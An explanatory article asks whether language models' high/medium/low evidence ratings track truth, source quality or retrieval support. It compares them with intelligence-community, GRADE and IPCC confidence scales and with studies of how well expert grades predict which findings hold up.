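# Do high, medium and low evidence ratings from language models track anything real?

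## What a rating of high, medium or low evidence could be tracking

Large language models can rate the evidence for each of their claims as high, medium or low. Users may ask for these ratings when they request a summary, and some models add them without being asked. Intelligence agencies, medical reviewers and climate scientists were grading claims in a few coarse steps before language models existed, and each field has written definitions of the steps. Language models often get no definition, so readers have to guess what "high" means.

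An evidence-strength rating of high, medium or low roughly indicates how much support a claim has. Much of the relevant research is about a related measure, stated confidence, which is the likelihood a model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. The two can differ, because a claim can be very likely true with hardly any documentation behind it, but people tend to treat them as the same.

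A model might write, "Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum in 1986. Evidence: high." The rating could mean that the claim is probably true, that the sources behind it are good (a newspaper from the time rather than a fan page), or that the documents the model fetched for this answer contain the date, whatever their quality. This last property is called retrieval support. Readers would like a claim to have all three properties, and some claims do.

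*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a case in which Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, gave the wrong year for a museum's opening. It gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, and Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported the opening a day later. The overview linked to a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. If the system had taken 1986 from Wikipedia, its claim would have been true, but its sources would have been just as poor.

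The same article describes the opposite case. A user asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the organisation's own website, an authoritative source that lists Ma among its inductees, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction.

Good evidence can lead to a false claim even when it is used faithfully. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, drew on a catalogue of 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. Nearly all carry a high evidence grade from before the reversal, and all now count as false. A model that rated the evidence for such a practice as high the year before the trial would have been right about the evidence but wrong about the treatment. A claim can also lose support and still be true. *Do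 Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out that withdrawing a piece of evidence does not make the earlier answer incorrect, because that depends on the remaining evidence.

These cases are not rare. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reported on 1,609 overviews that answered short factual questions. About 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully backed by the pages they cited; another 52% were right and contained at least one claim without backing. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since correctness covered only the fact in question while support covered every claim in the overview. (Oumi, the startup behind the test, also sells tools for building the kind of checking model it used.)

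Source quality and retrieval support can also vary independently. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. They found that 30.6% misrepresented the source, and 27.1% pointed to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, chose an unsuitable source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misrepresented them less (12.3%). The study also scored whether a source's purpose fitted the query, and 0.42% of citations failed on all counts, the share expected if the failures were independent. A model did the scoring, and it judged suitability by the type of publication, so a careful blog and a careless one got the same mark. Still, a rating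 that tracked source quality would have been a poor guide to whether the answer represented its sources accurately.

In biomedicine, the sources are mostly respectable, but they often don't fully support the claims they are cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) includes an audit of 4,649 citations, all to real papers or trial records. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim they accompanied, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper (10.6% by a second model's count).

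### How a model comes to give a label

How a label is produced affects what it can track. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 publications on how models express uncertainty in language. In 78% of them, researchers prompted the model to express uncertainty, and 61% used numbers to express it. Only 19% dealt with uncertainty expressed within ordinary prose, which is the form most users see.

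One common method is to request the rating after the model has answered, using a second prompt that shows it the question and its answer. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also uses a ten-step scale with those end points, and converts each phrase to the middle of its range for use in calculations.

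The drawback of asking afterwards is that the model is then judging its own answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six openly available models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as something the user had written. On a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", confidence was on average 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, even though the answer and the evidence were unchanged.

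A model can also give its rating together with its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, then swapped in other answers and had the model fill in only the probability. The reference answer got 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same number. An answer of the wrong kind altogether got a low probability, 18% on average. So the five small models tested could tell a sensible answer from a silly one, which is much easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one.

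Some researchers ask for the rating before the model answers. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a rating given then estimates whether the model will solve the question, while one given afterwards estimates whether that particular answer is right. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the later ratings were more accurate nearly everywhere, though the improvement was mostly modest and was largest in mathematics.

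Models also express confidence without being asked, by writing "I think" or "definitely". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with a key detail left out. They then sorted the wording of the replies into three levels. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

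Finally, a second model, or a second run of the same one, can read the answer and assign the label. This judge may also see the full reasoning behind the answer, or the retrieved documents. A label from a judge that has the documents could directly measure how well they support the answer. If the judge sees only the answer, its label depends on what it learned in training, much as the first model's own label does.

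### How to measure whether the labels work

Suppose a model answers 300 questions and labels the evidence for each answer high, medium or low. Researchers then check the answers and ask readers how likely they think an answer with each label is to be right.

| Label | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Readers assume | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
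| Medium | 70 | 42 | 28 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Low | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The labels are in the right order, with accuracy falling from high to medium to low. How good they are depends on whether one cares about discrimination or calibration. Discrimination is how well the labels separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the labels stand for. Calibration is how closely the confidence a label conveys matches the share of answers that are correct. If "high" means 90%, then nine in ten answers rated high should be correct.

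The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"; medical studies call the same quantity the C-index. The name is worse than the idea. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the correct one has the higher label. Ties count half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The example has 197 correct and 103 wrong answers, which make 20,291 pairs. The correct answer has the higher label in 6,650 of them, and 9,801 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (6,650 + 4,900.5) ÷ 20,291, or about 0.57. A perfect rating would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5, so this is a poor result, even though the labels looked reasonable in the table. Much of the reason is that two thirds of the answers are labelled "high", and the label can't distinguish correct from wrong answers within that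 group.

Real results can be just as low. Sadi and colleagues coded the hedges that models volunteered, which had an AUROC of 0.56. Asking a model for its confidence can give better results. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), confidence stated along with the answer reached 0.73 in mathematics, and confidence stated in a second pass, with instructions to verify the reasoning, reached 0.74.

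For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level and averages the gaps, weighted by how many answers sit at that level:

ECE = Σ (answers at the level ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

With the readers' assumptions from the table, this is (200/300 × 20) + (70/300 × 10) + (30/300 × 10), or about 16.7 points. Most of the error comes from the label "high", which is the most frequent and the most misleading.

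Someone has to choose a number for each label before ECE can be calculated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven phrases evenly, which puts "high" at 83%, "medium" at 50% and "low" at 17%. Using those values for the same 300 answers and labels lowers ECE to 14.3 points. Telling readers that the labels mean 70%, 60% and 50% lowers it to zero. AUROC stays at 0.57 throughout because it depends only on the order of the labels.

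A good ECE therefore proves little by itself. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which half of all answers were right. A rule that gave every answer 50% confidence had a perfect ECE, but its AUROC was 0.50, so it was useless for choosing between answers. A second rule rated only how easy each question was and ignored the answer given. It had an almost perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. This second result is more worrying, because a model that had only learned which subjects are hard would look well informed on both measures.

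Neither measure fits the case where the yardstick is another person's grade, on the same scale, rather than a right or wrong answer. For that, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which is agreement between two raters after removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert rates the evidence behind the same 300 answers as high for 150, medium for 90 and low for 60. If the expert and the model agree on 165 answers, their agreement is 55%, but two raters who assigned labels at the same rates without looking at the answers would agree on 42%. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.55 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42), or about 0.22, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Unweighted kappa counts a disagreement between high and low the same as one between high and medium,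 while weighted versions count the larger disagreement more heavily.

Two raters can agree closely and both be wrong. The raters in Sadi and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether answers were correct, but both had been marking replies that only asked for clarification as wrong, against the study's own rules. The researchers had to change 247 labels. An expert and a model that both overrate famous journals would also agree closely.

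### What would count as tracking something real

If the label is about truth, answers marked high must be correct more often than answers marked low, on questions with known answers and in a sample large enough to rule out luck. The 300 answers would barely be enough. With only 30 in the low group, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 67%, so the difference between medium and low may be noise. The rating should also beat one based only on the question's difficulty, and the cleanest way to check is to compare the ratings of right and wrong answers to the same question. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on the label, but a poorly calibrated rating that separates right answers from wrong ones well still contains information about accuracy, even though the labels express it badly.

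If a rating tracks source quality, it should agree with grades from specialists who have examined the studies without seeing the model's label. Kappa should be well above zero, or AUROC for distinguishing strong evidence from weak should be well above 0.5. Most well-supported claims are also true, so a rating that tracks truth could pass this test too. The overturned medical practices help distinguish the two, because a rating of the evidence available before the trial that overturned the practice should be high even though the claim is false.

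Retrieval support can be checked by comparing an answer with the documents it cites. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), clinical reviewers saw each answer with its cited records and graded it as fully, partially or not supported, separately from whether it was correct. A label that tracks retrieval support should be higher for better-supported answers, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. *ProvenAI* (2026) adds a test that needs no reviewer, which removes one document and checks whether the answer or its citations change. The same test can be applied to a label. For example, a model could be asked when the Marley museum opened, first with the Gleaner's report and then without it. The model may well get the year right both times from its training, but a label that tracks retrieval support should drop when the report is removed.

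## What intelligence agencies, medical reviewers and climate scientists mean by the labels

People who grade evidence professionally have usually had to define their grades in writing, often after a vague one caused problems. The US intelligence agencies have documented their own problems with vague grades unusually well.

### From odds to confidence levels

In March 1951 the agencies issued a jointly agreed report, a National Intelligence Estimate, which called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the report, what odds that meant. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering that the chance of an attack was about 65%. The planning head had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed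 to the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's remedy was a chart that assigned numbers to five phrases, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this made language seem more precise than it was, and he gave up trying to make the chart official.

The chart gave odds but did not show how much evidence supported them. "Probable" meant about 75% whether an analyst had a file of photographs or only a hunch. In an example from the same essay, a briefing officer describes a newly photographed airfield as "almost certainly" military, because every aircraft on it is military and the buildings match those at known bases. The officer adds that the country will "probably" lengthen the runways, an estimate that Kent describes as made almost without evidence.

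In January 1976 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried giving readers a percentage for the chance that a judgment was valid and a letter for analysts' confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low) (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*). The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 (17%) replied. Most liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters, so in July the DIA kept the percentages and dropped the letters. Readers who didn't reply may have felt differently. The percentages faded within a few years, which one analyst from the time blamed on poor training and a failure to track which judgments had turned out right.

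The word "confidence" stayed in use, mostly without a definition. In 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released a paper on the term's history that staff at the National Intelligence University had written about five years earlier (ODNI 2024). The paper lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In that estimate, the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was still working on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that parts of this work were growing. Almost nobody asked at the time what "high confidence" meant. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that it could have meant a 90% chance that the judgment was true, or a 60% chance with most analysts agreeing that the judgment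 was likely to be correct.

The Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a reform law in 2004. Under it, reviewers check whether intelligence reports properly "express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". In 2005 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, began printing an explanation of its terms. Marchio reproduces the definitions, which in substance are:

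| Confidence | What it generally means |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the nature of the question allows a solid judgment, or both. The judgment may still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and has credible sources, but its quality or corroboration falls short of what "high" needs. |
| Low | The information is of doubtful credibility or plausibility, or too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or there are serious concerns about the source. |

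The "or" in the first row means an analyst can have high confidence because the information is good or because the question is easy, and a reader can't tell which.

The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme opens with definitions in which likelihood refers to the event and confidence refers to the information, but the analysts didn't keep to them. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, found that its key judgments used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable something was. The estimate never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same prediction. The analysts judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, but readers could not tell whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%.

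A rule for all the agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203, came out the same year. Analysts had to state their confidence and explain the basis for it, but the directive did not define the levels. Senior readers complained that they found the statements confusing, and a revision followed. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts a scale for likelihood, with two sets of words that they should preferably not mix:

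| Chance | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive has no such table for confidence. Analysts may base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, so each agency has to supply its own meaning.

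How often analysts use even the likelihood scale is unclear. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates from memory that "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the scale.

The National Intelligence University staff found that most agencies had accepted the Council's three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them. All put the quality of sources first. Some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance that someone was deceiving them. The same evidence could therefore get different labels at different agencies. The staff also describe what "appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products", but give no figures. If they are right, readers learned little from the label in most cases, just as they did from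 "high" in the example of 300 answers.

The staff set out four options. The agencies could reinforce the system by agreeing on common definitions and testing them before making them official. They could refine it by rebuilding the idea of confidence itself, on the grounds that it came from statistics and may not suit judgments made in words. They could replace it with another way of conveying uncertainty, or do nothing. The staff don't pick one, but they note that reinforcing the system only makes sense if the underlying idea is sound, and they suspect it isn't.

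*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes a narrower use of confidence. The estimate starts from a base rate, meaning how often something happens in comparable cases, and confidence determines how far the analyst's own view may move the estimate from that rate. Suppose coups succeed in 20% of comparable cases and an analyst thinks this one has a 70% chance. High confidence would put the final estimate near 70%, and low confidence would put it near 20%. The reader then gets a single probability that already reflects the analyst's confidence.

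### Near-certainty with low confidence

The university staff give two invented examples to show how likelihood and confidence fit together. They find it plausible for an analyst to say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence. They call it nonsensical to say "almost certainly" with low confidence, because the things that make an analyst sure of a judgment are mostly the same things that make its basis sound.

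In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at a site called al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser retell the episode from Hayden's memoir. Analysts were virtually certain that the site was military. Hayden told Bush that it was of course part of a weapons programme, but that nobody could find the other parts, such as a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel or any work on a bomb. "So I can only give this to you with low confidence", he said. Bush answered that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which low confidence made very hard to show, and decided against a strike. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

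The story depends on one participant's recollection, and the label was not the only reason to hold back. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. Still, the example seems coherent. Hayden seems to have been sure because no other explanation made sense, and unsure of the basis because the direct evidence was missing. A single rating on a scale from low to high could not have conveyed both facts.

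Officials can also use the same label to dismiss a report. In June 2025 a leaked DIA assessment found that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. A senior DIA official told Defense One (2025) that it was a "preliminary, low confidence assessment", because the agency had not yet been able to examine the sites. Fortune reported that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, repeated the words "low confidence" while the administration was insisting that the strikes had obliterated the programme. Under the Council's definitions, low confidence means that the information is thin or doubtful, which doesn't make the opposite conclusion any more likely.

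### Splitting confidence into parts

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the problem starts with treating confidence as a single thing. They define confidence as the degree to which analysts believe they have a sound basis for judging a probability, and divide it into three parts.

*Reliability of available evidence* is how much a judgment depends on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand. A doctor may tell a patient that a disease is very unlikely simply because it is rare, or may reach the same conclusion after a long series of tests. The probability could be the same in both cases, but it rests on evidence about this patient only after the tests. In principle, one could measure this by asking how much the judgment would have differed if the analyst had started with no opinion.

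*Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely informed people could differ about the right probability. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the leader of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team had recently had successes, whereas he had worked on the Iraq estimate and had become wary of circumstantial evidence. Both had access to much the same intelligence, so a grade for the sources alone would not have shown the disagreement.

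*Responsiveness to new information* means how much a judgment could shift with further study, given the time and money available. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and waiting increased the risk that the people inside would leave. The evidence was still circumstantial, but it was unlikely to improve, which was a reason to act.

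To test whether these distinctions matter to practitioners, the researchers surveyed 223 national security professionals, mostly military officers, at the National War College in Washington. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel, with details varied at random. In the rescue, for example, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was 60% or 75%, there was little or a lot of reliable evidence, the analysts disagreed minimally or significantly, and further investigation could or probably would not change their assessment.

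Officers were more likely to support acting when the probability was higher, when there was less disagreement and when the chance of learning more was lower. More reliable evidence also raised support, but the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Yet the agencies all put the quality of sources first when they choose a label. The officers gave reliability more weight when asked whether a decision would be hard to defend to the public.

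They also combined the parts sensibly, in a way that a single "moderate" rating would not have allowed. When further study could change the assessment, they wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When it probably couldn't, they were more willing to wait if the analysts disagreed (an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if they agreed (4.3).

A second experiment tested whether people without training could produce such ratings. One thousand people recruited online each gave probabilities for ten political events, such as Britain leaving the European Union by the end of 2016. For each forecast they also rated, on five-point scales, how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people could differ, and how much further study could change their answer. Participants gave all three the same score only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the scores differed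 by at least three points.

Random clicking would also produce different scores, so the researchers checked whether particular questions drew particular patterns, and found that they did. On whether Hillary Clinton would become president, respondents reported plenty of reliable information and little chance of changing their minds, but thought that reasonable people could well disagree. The experiment measured whether people could tell the three ideas apart, which is easier than rating them accurately. A model could take the same test, and if it gave all three the same score every time, its "evidence" rating would probably reflect only a general feeling of sureness.

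### How medical reviewers grade a body of evidence

Medicine has a more detailed procedure. GRADE, which many systematic reviews and clinical guidelines use, rates the certainty of evidence for one outcome at a time. A drug might have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes. There are four levels:

| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
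| High | The reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different. |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate. |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate. |

GRADE defines its levels by closeness to the true effect, whereas the National Intelligence Council defines confidence mainly by the state of the information. GRADE reviewers can't look up the true effect, so they arrive at a level by examining the studies. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, traditionally starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which patients or their doctors choose the treatment, starts at low.

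Reviewers then rate the evidence down, usually by one or two levels, for any of five reasons:

- Risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, for example patients who knew which treatment they were getting.
- Inconsistency: the studies give different results and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: there are too few patients, or the range of plausible effects is too wide to settle the matter.
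- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results have probably stayed in a drawer.

Medical reviewers can also rate evidence up, mostly when it comes from observational studies. They do this when the effect is very large, when it grows with the dose, or when the likely distortions would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

The steps involve choices, including what question to ask of the evidence. Suppose several good trials find that a drug reduces pain by 4 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range of 1 to 7. If the question is whether the drug reduces pain at all, imprecision is no problem because the whole range is above zero, and the certainty is high. If the question is whether patients would notice the reduction, and they only notice a change of 3 points or more, reviewers would lower the certainty to moderate because the range includes effects too small to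 matter.

Gordon Guyatt, one of the founders of GRADE, has been working on an AI tool to assign these ratings. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists what a human reviewer still has to specify for the tool. The reviewer has to give the exact question (which patients, which treatment, compared with what, for which outcome), the source for how common the outcome is without treatment, and the threshold for rating certainty. If the threshold is the smallest difference that matters to patients, the reviewer has to supply a figure for every outcome. The reviewer also chooses the statistical model for combining the studies and decides how much of the evidence has to come from badly flawed studies before the rating drops. Most of these decisions define the question, so a more capable model would still need someone to make them, or would have to make them itself and include them in its output.

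### How the climate panel combines evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, bases its confidence levels on two ratings. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine boxes, and confidence increases towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. Authors then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula converts a box into a level, so two teams could choose different levels for the same box.

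Rating agreement separately lets climate scientists describe a case that the Council's definitions handle badly, where the evidence is good but reasonable opinions still vary widely. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that forecasts of warming or sea-level rise come from detailed simulations, but scientists with different models or data can get substantially different answers. An analyst limited to "high", "moderate" and "low" would have to combine the quality of the evidence and the range of opinion into one rating, and readers would have to guess how.

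The panel also has a separate scale for likelihood, which it normally uses only where its confidence is high or very high. "Likely" means at least 66% to the panel but 55 to 80% under the American Directive 203. "Very likely" means at least 90% to the panel and 80 to 95% under the directive. A model trained on both kinds of document is therefore trained on different official meanings for the same words, as well as on writing by the many people who use them with no official meaning.

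### What a model would need to see

| | US intelligence | GRADE | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the label | A judgment about events or intentions | The estimated effect of a treatment on one outcome | A scientific finding |
| What the rater examines | Quality and corroboration of sources, and how far the question allows a solid answer; in some agencies also assumptions and possible deception | Study design, the five reasons for rating down and the three for rating up | Type, amount, quality and consistency of evidence, and agreement |
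| What a model would need | The underlying reports, how each source came by its information, and what is missing | All the relevant studies with their methods and results, signs of unpublished ones, and a threshold | Research from many groups and methods, and a way to tell which results are independent |

The labels in all three systems mainly describe the quality of the evidence. Follow-up studies of experts can show whether the labels also predict which claims turn out to be true. None of the labels records retrieval support, because the rules assume that the rater has read the documents and described them correctly. That is a large assumption for language models, because the models in Seo and colleagues' study often misrepresented the sources they cited.

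A model with web search usually retrieves a handful of pages. If one is the summary of a single trial, the model can check that the trial was randomised and perhaps how wide the range of plausible effects is. It can't determine from that summary whether other trials found the same thing, or whether some were never published. Similarly, five websites that copied one press release look like five independent sources in agreement unless the model can trace them back to it.

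A model that answers from memory has even less to go on, because it has no documents to grade. It is more like the doctor who knows that a disease is rare but hasn't run any tests. It may still give the right label, for instance because its training data included a published GRADE rating for the same question. That would be useful to the reader, but the model would be repeating someone else's assessment rather than making one, and it would have no rating to repeat for a question that no panel had reviewed.

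The label for a simple fact also depends on the rating system. Under the Council's definitions, a model with the Daily Gleaner's report on the Marley museum could reasonably assign high confidence to the opening date, because the source is good and the question is easy. On the climate panel's grid, one newspaper report might count as limited evidence, and Wikipedia's two conflicting years would lower the agreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser would object to counting sources here, because one decisive source can be enough. GRADE does not apply, because it rates evidence about treatments.

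## Follow-up studies: do experts' own ratings predict what holds up?

Nobody can look up a treatment's true effect, so researchers check GRADE ratings either by waiting for more trials or by taking a question that already has many and initially ignoring the later ones.

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2015) took the second approach. The study started from 37 reports by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The reports contained 50 bodies of evidence that the Cochrane reviewers had graded high, each with more than eight randomised trials. An investigator put the trials in order of publication and cut each series off at several points, such as after the first four trials and after the first six. This produced 160 partial bodies of evidence, each with a description of the trials, their flaws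 and the combined result so far.

Thirteen professional reviewers then graded these documents without knowing the full review's results. Two people graded each document independently and resolved any disagreement by discussion or with a third. They used an American version of GRADE whose lowest level is "insufficient" rather than "very low". They rated 17 documents high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 insufficient.

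Before any discussion, agreement between the two graders was 0.56 on the intraclass correlation, where 1 is full agreement. The graders had the same document, written guidance and a practice exercise, although nearly half had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer. A language model could therefore disagree with one of these experts fairly often and still agree with that expert at least as well as a second expert would.

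The researchers called an early estimate stable if it was similar in size to the estimate in the full review and its statistical significance had not changed. They tried three definitions of "similar". The C-index for separating stable estimates from unstable ones was between 0.56 and 0.58, about as poor as the 0.57 for the invented labels for 300 answers.

The grades also matched people's expectations poorly. In a survey, 208 producers and users of systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable, and at most 33% of insufficient ones. Under the strictest definition of stability, the actual figures were 71% and 54%. The gap between the top and bottom grades was therefore 17 points, rather than the expected 53 or more. Only the moderate grade performed about as expected.

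Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low and insufficient grades were too strict. Two of them belong to the GRADE Working Group and three helped write the American guidance, so they are hardly hostile to the system. But their choice of evidence could have produced much of this result, because every question in their sample had ended with a high grade. When later trials contradict early ones, the inconsistency often keeps the grade below high, so such questions would rarely have entered the sample. The study therefore left out many cases where a low grade would have been a useful warning.

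The result for high grades is uncertain because only 17 documents received them. Twelve of the 17 were stable under the strictest definition, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 90%.

### Reviews before and after an update

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of selecting only questions with a high final grade. It takes 150 Cochrane reviews that gained new data in an update between 2016 and 2021 and compares the main result before and after. The original review authors had assigned the grades.

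| Certainty before the update | Reviews | Same direction and significance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 (76%) |
| Low | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75%) |

High-certainty results held up well. The other three levels were hard to tell apart, and very-low-certainty results held up as well as moderate-certainty ones. Effect sizes typically changed by a factor of 1.06 in high-certainty reviews and by 1.12 to 1.33 at the other levels, in no clear order.

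The counts in the table give a C-index of about 0.60. Merging moderate, low and very low into one level lowers it only to 0.59, so the four-level scale predicted whether a result would survive an update little better than a two-level scale of "high" and "not high".

The reasons behind the grades may be more informative than the grades. Djulbegovic and colleagues also counted how many kinds of limitation each review reported, such as risk of bias or imprecision. The share of stable results fell from 93% with no limitations to 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. Some of these differences may be noise, but the results are at least in the order a reader would expect, which isn't true of the results by grade.

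Finer scales do help when raters can tell the cases apart. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events into categories matching common phrases such as "likely". The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters had been making finer distinctions than the phrases could express. The Cochrane reviews give little sign that reviewers could make such distinctions below "high", at least as measured by stability.

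### Whether stability is a fair test

An updated estimate includes the old trials, which makes it easier for the result to stay stable. In the typical high-certainty review, the update reduced the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision) to 0.87 of its former size. Information is roughly proportional to one over the square of the standard error, so about three quarters of the information in the new estimate was already in the old one. Updates to lower-certainty reviews tended to add more new information, so their results had more opportunity to change. This difference may explain some of the advantage of high-certainty evidence.

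The use of statistical significance also makes the grades look better at predicting what holds up. Suppose two small trials find that a drug halves the risk of a stroke, but the range of plausible effects is too wide to rule out no benefit, so reviewers lower the grade for imprecision. Then a large trial finds the same halving with a much narrower range. Both studies would count the result as changed because it has become significant. They would then treat the low grade as a correct prediction, even though the large trial confirmed the original estimate.

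In other cases the test makes a correct low grade look too strict. If patients in every trial of a painkiller know that they are getting the drug, they may report less pain because they expect to. Ten more trials of the same kind will find the same exaggerated benefit, so the estimate will be stable even though it deserves a low grade for risk of bias.

Both studies, then, measure whether a later review will agree with an earlier one. That agreement matters to people who write guidelines and don't want to revise them every year, but it is weaker evidence about whether the treatment works as well as the review reports.

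### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

Many intelligence forecasts are easier to check because they are about events that clearly do or don't happen. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The internal versions of the analysts' reports gave a number from 0 to 10 for the chance of each event, but the finished reports left these numbers out. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

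The researchers scored 1,514 forecasts, and 94% of them gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The AUROC was 0.94, far higher than in any of the GRADE studies. It was 0.95 for senior analysts, 0.91 for junior analysts, and 0.91 even for the harder forecasts.

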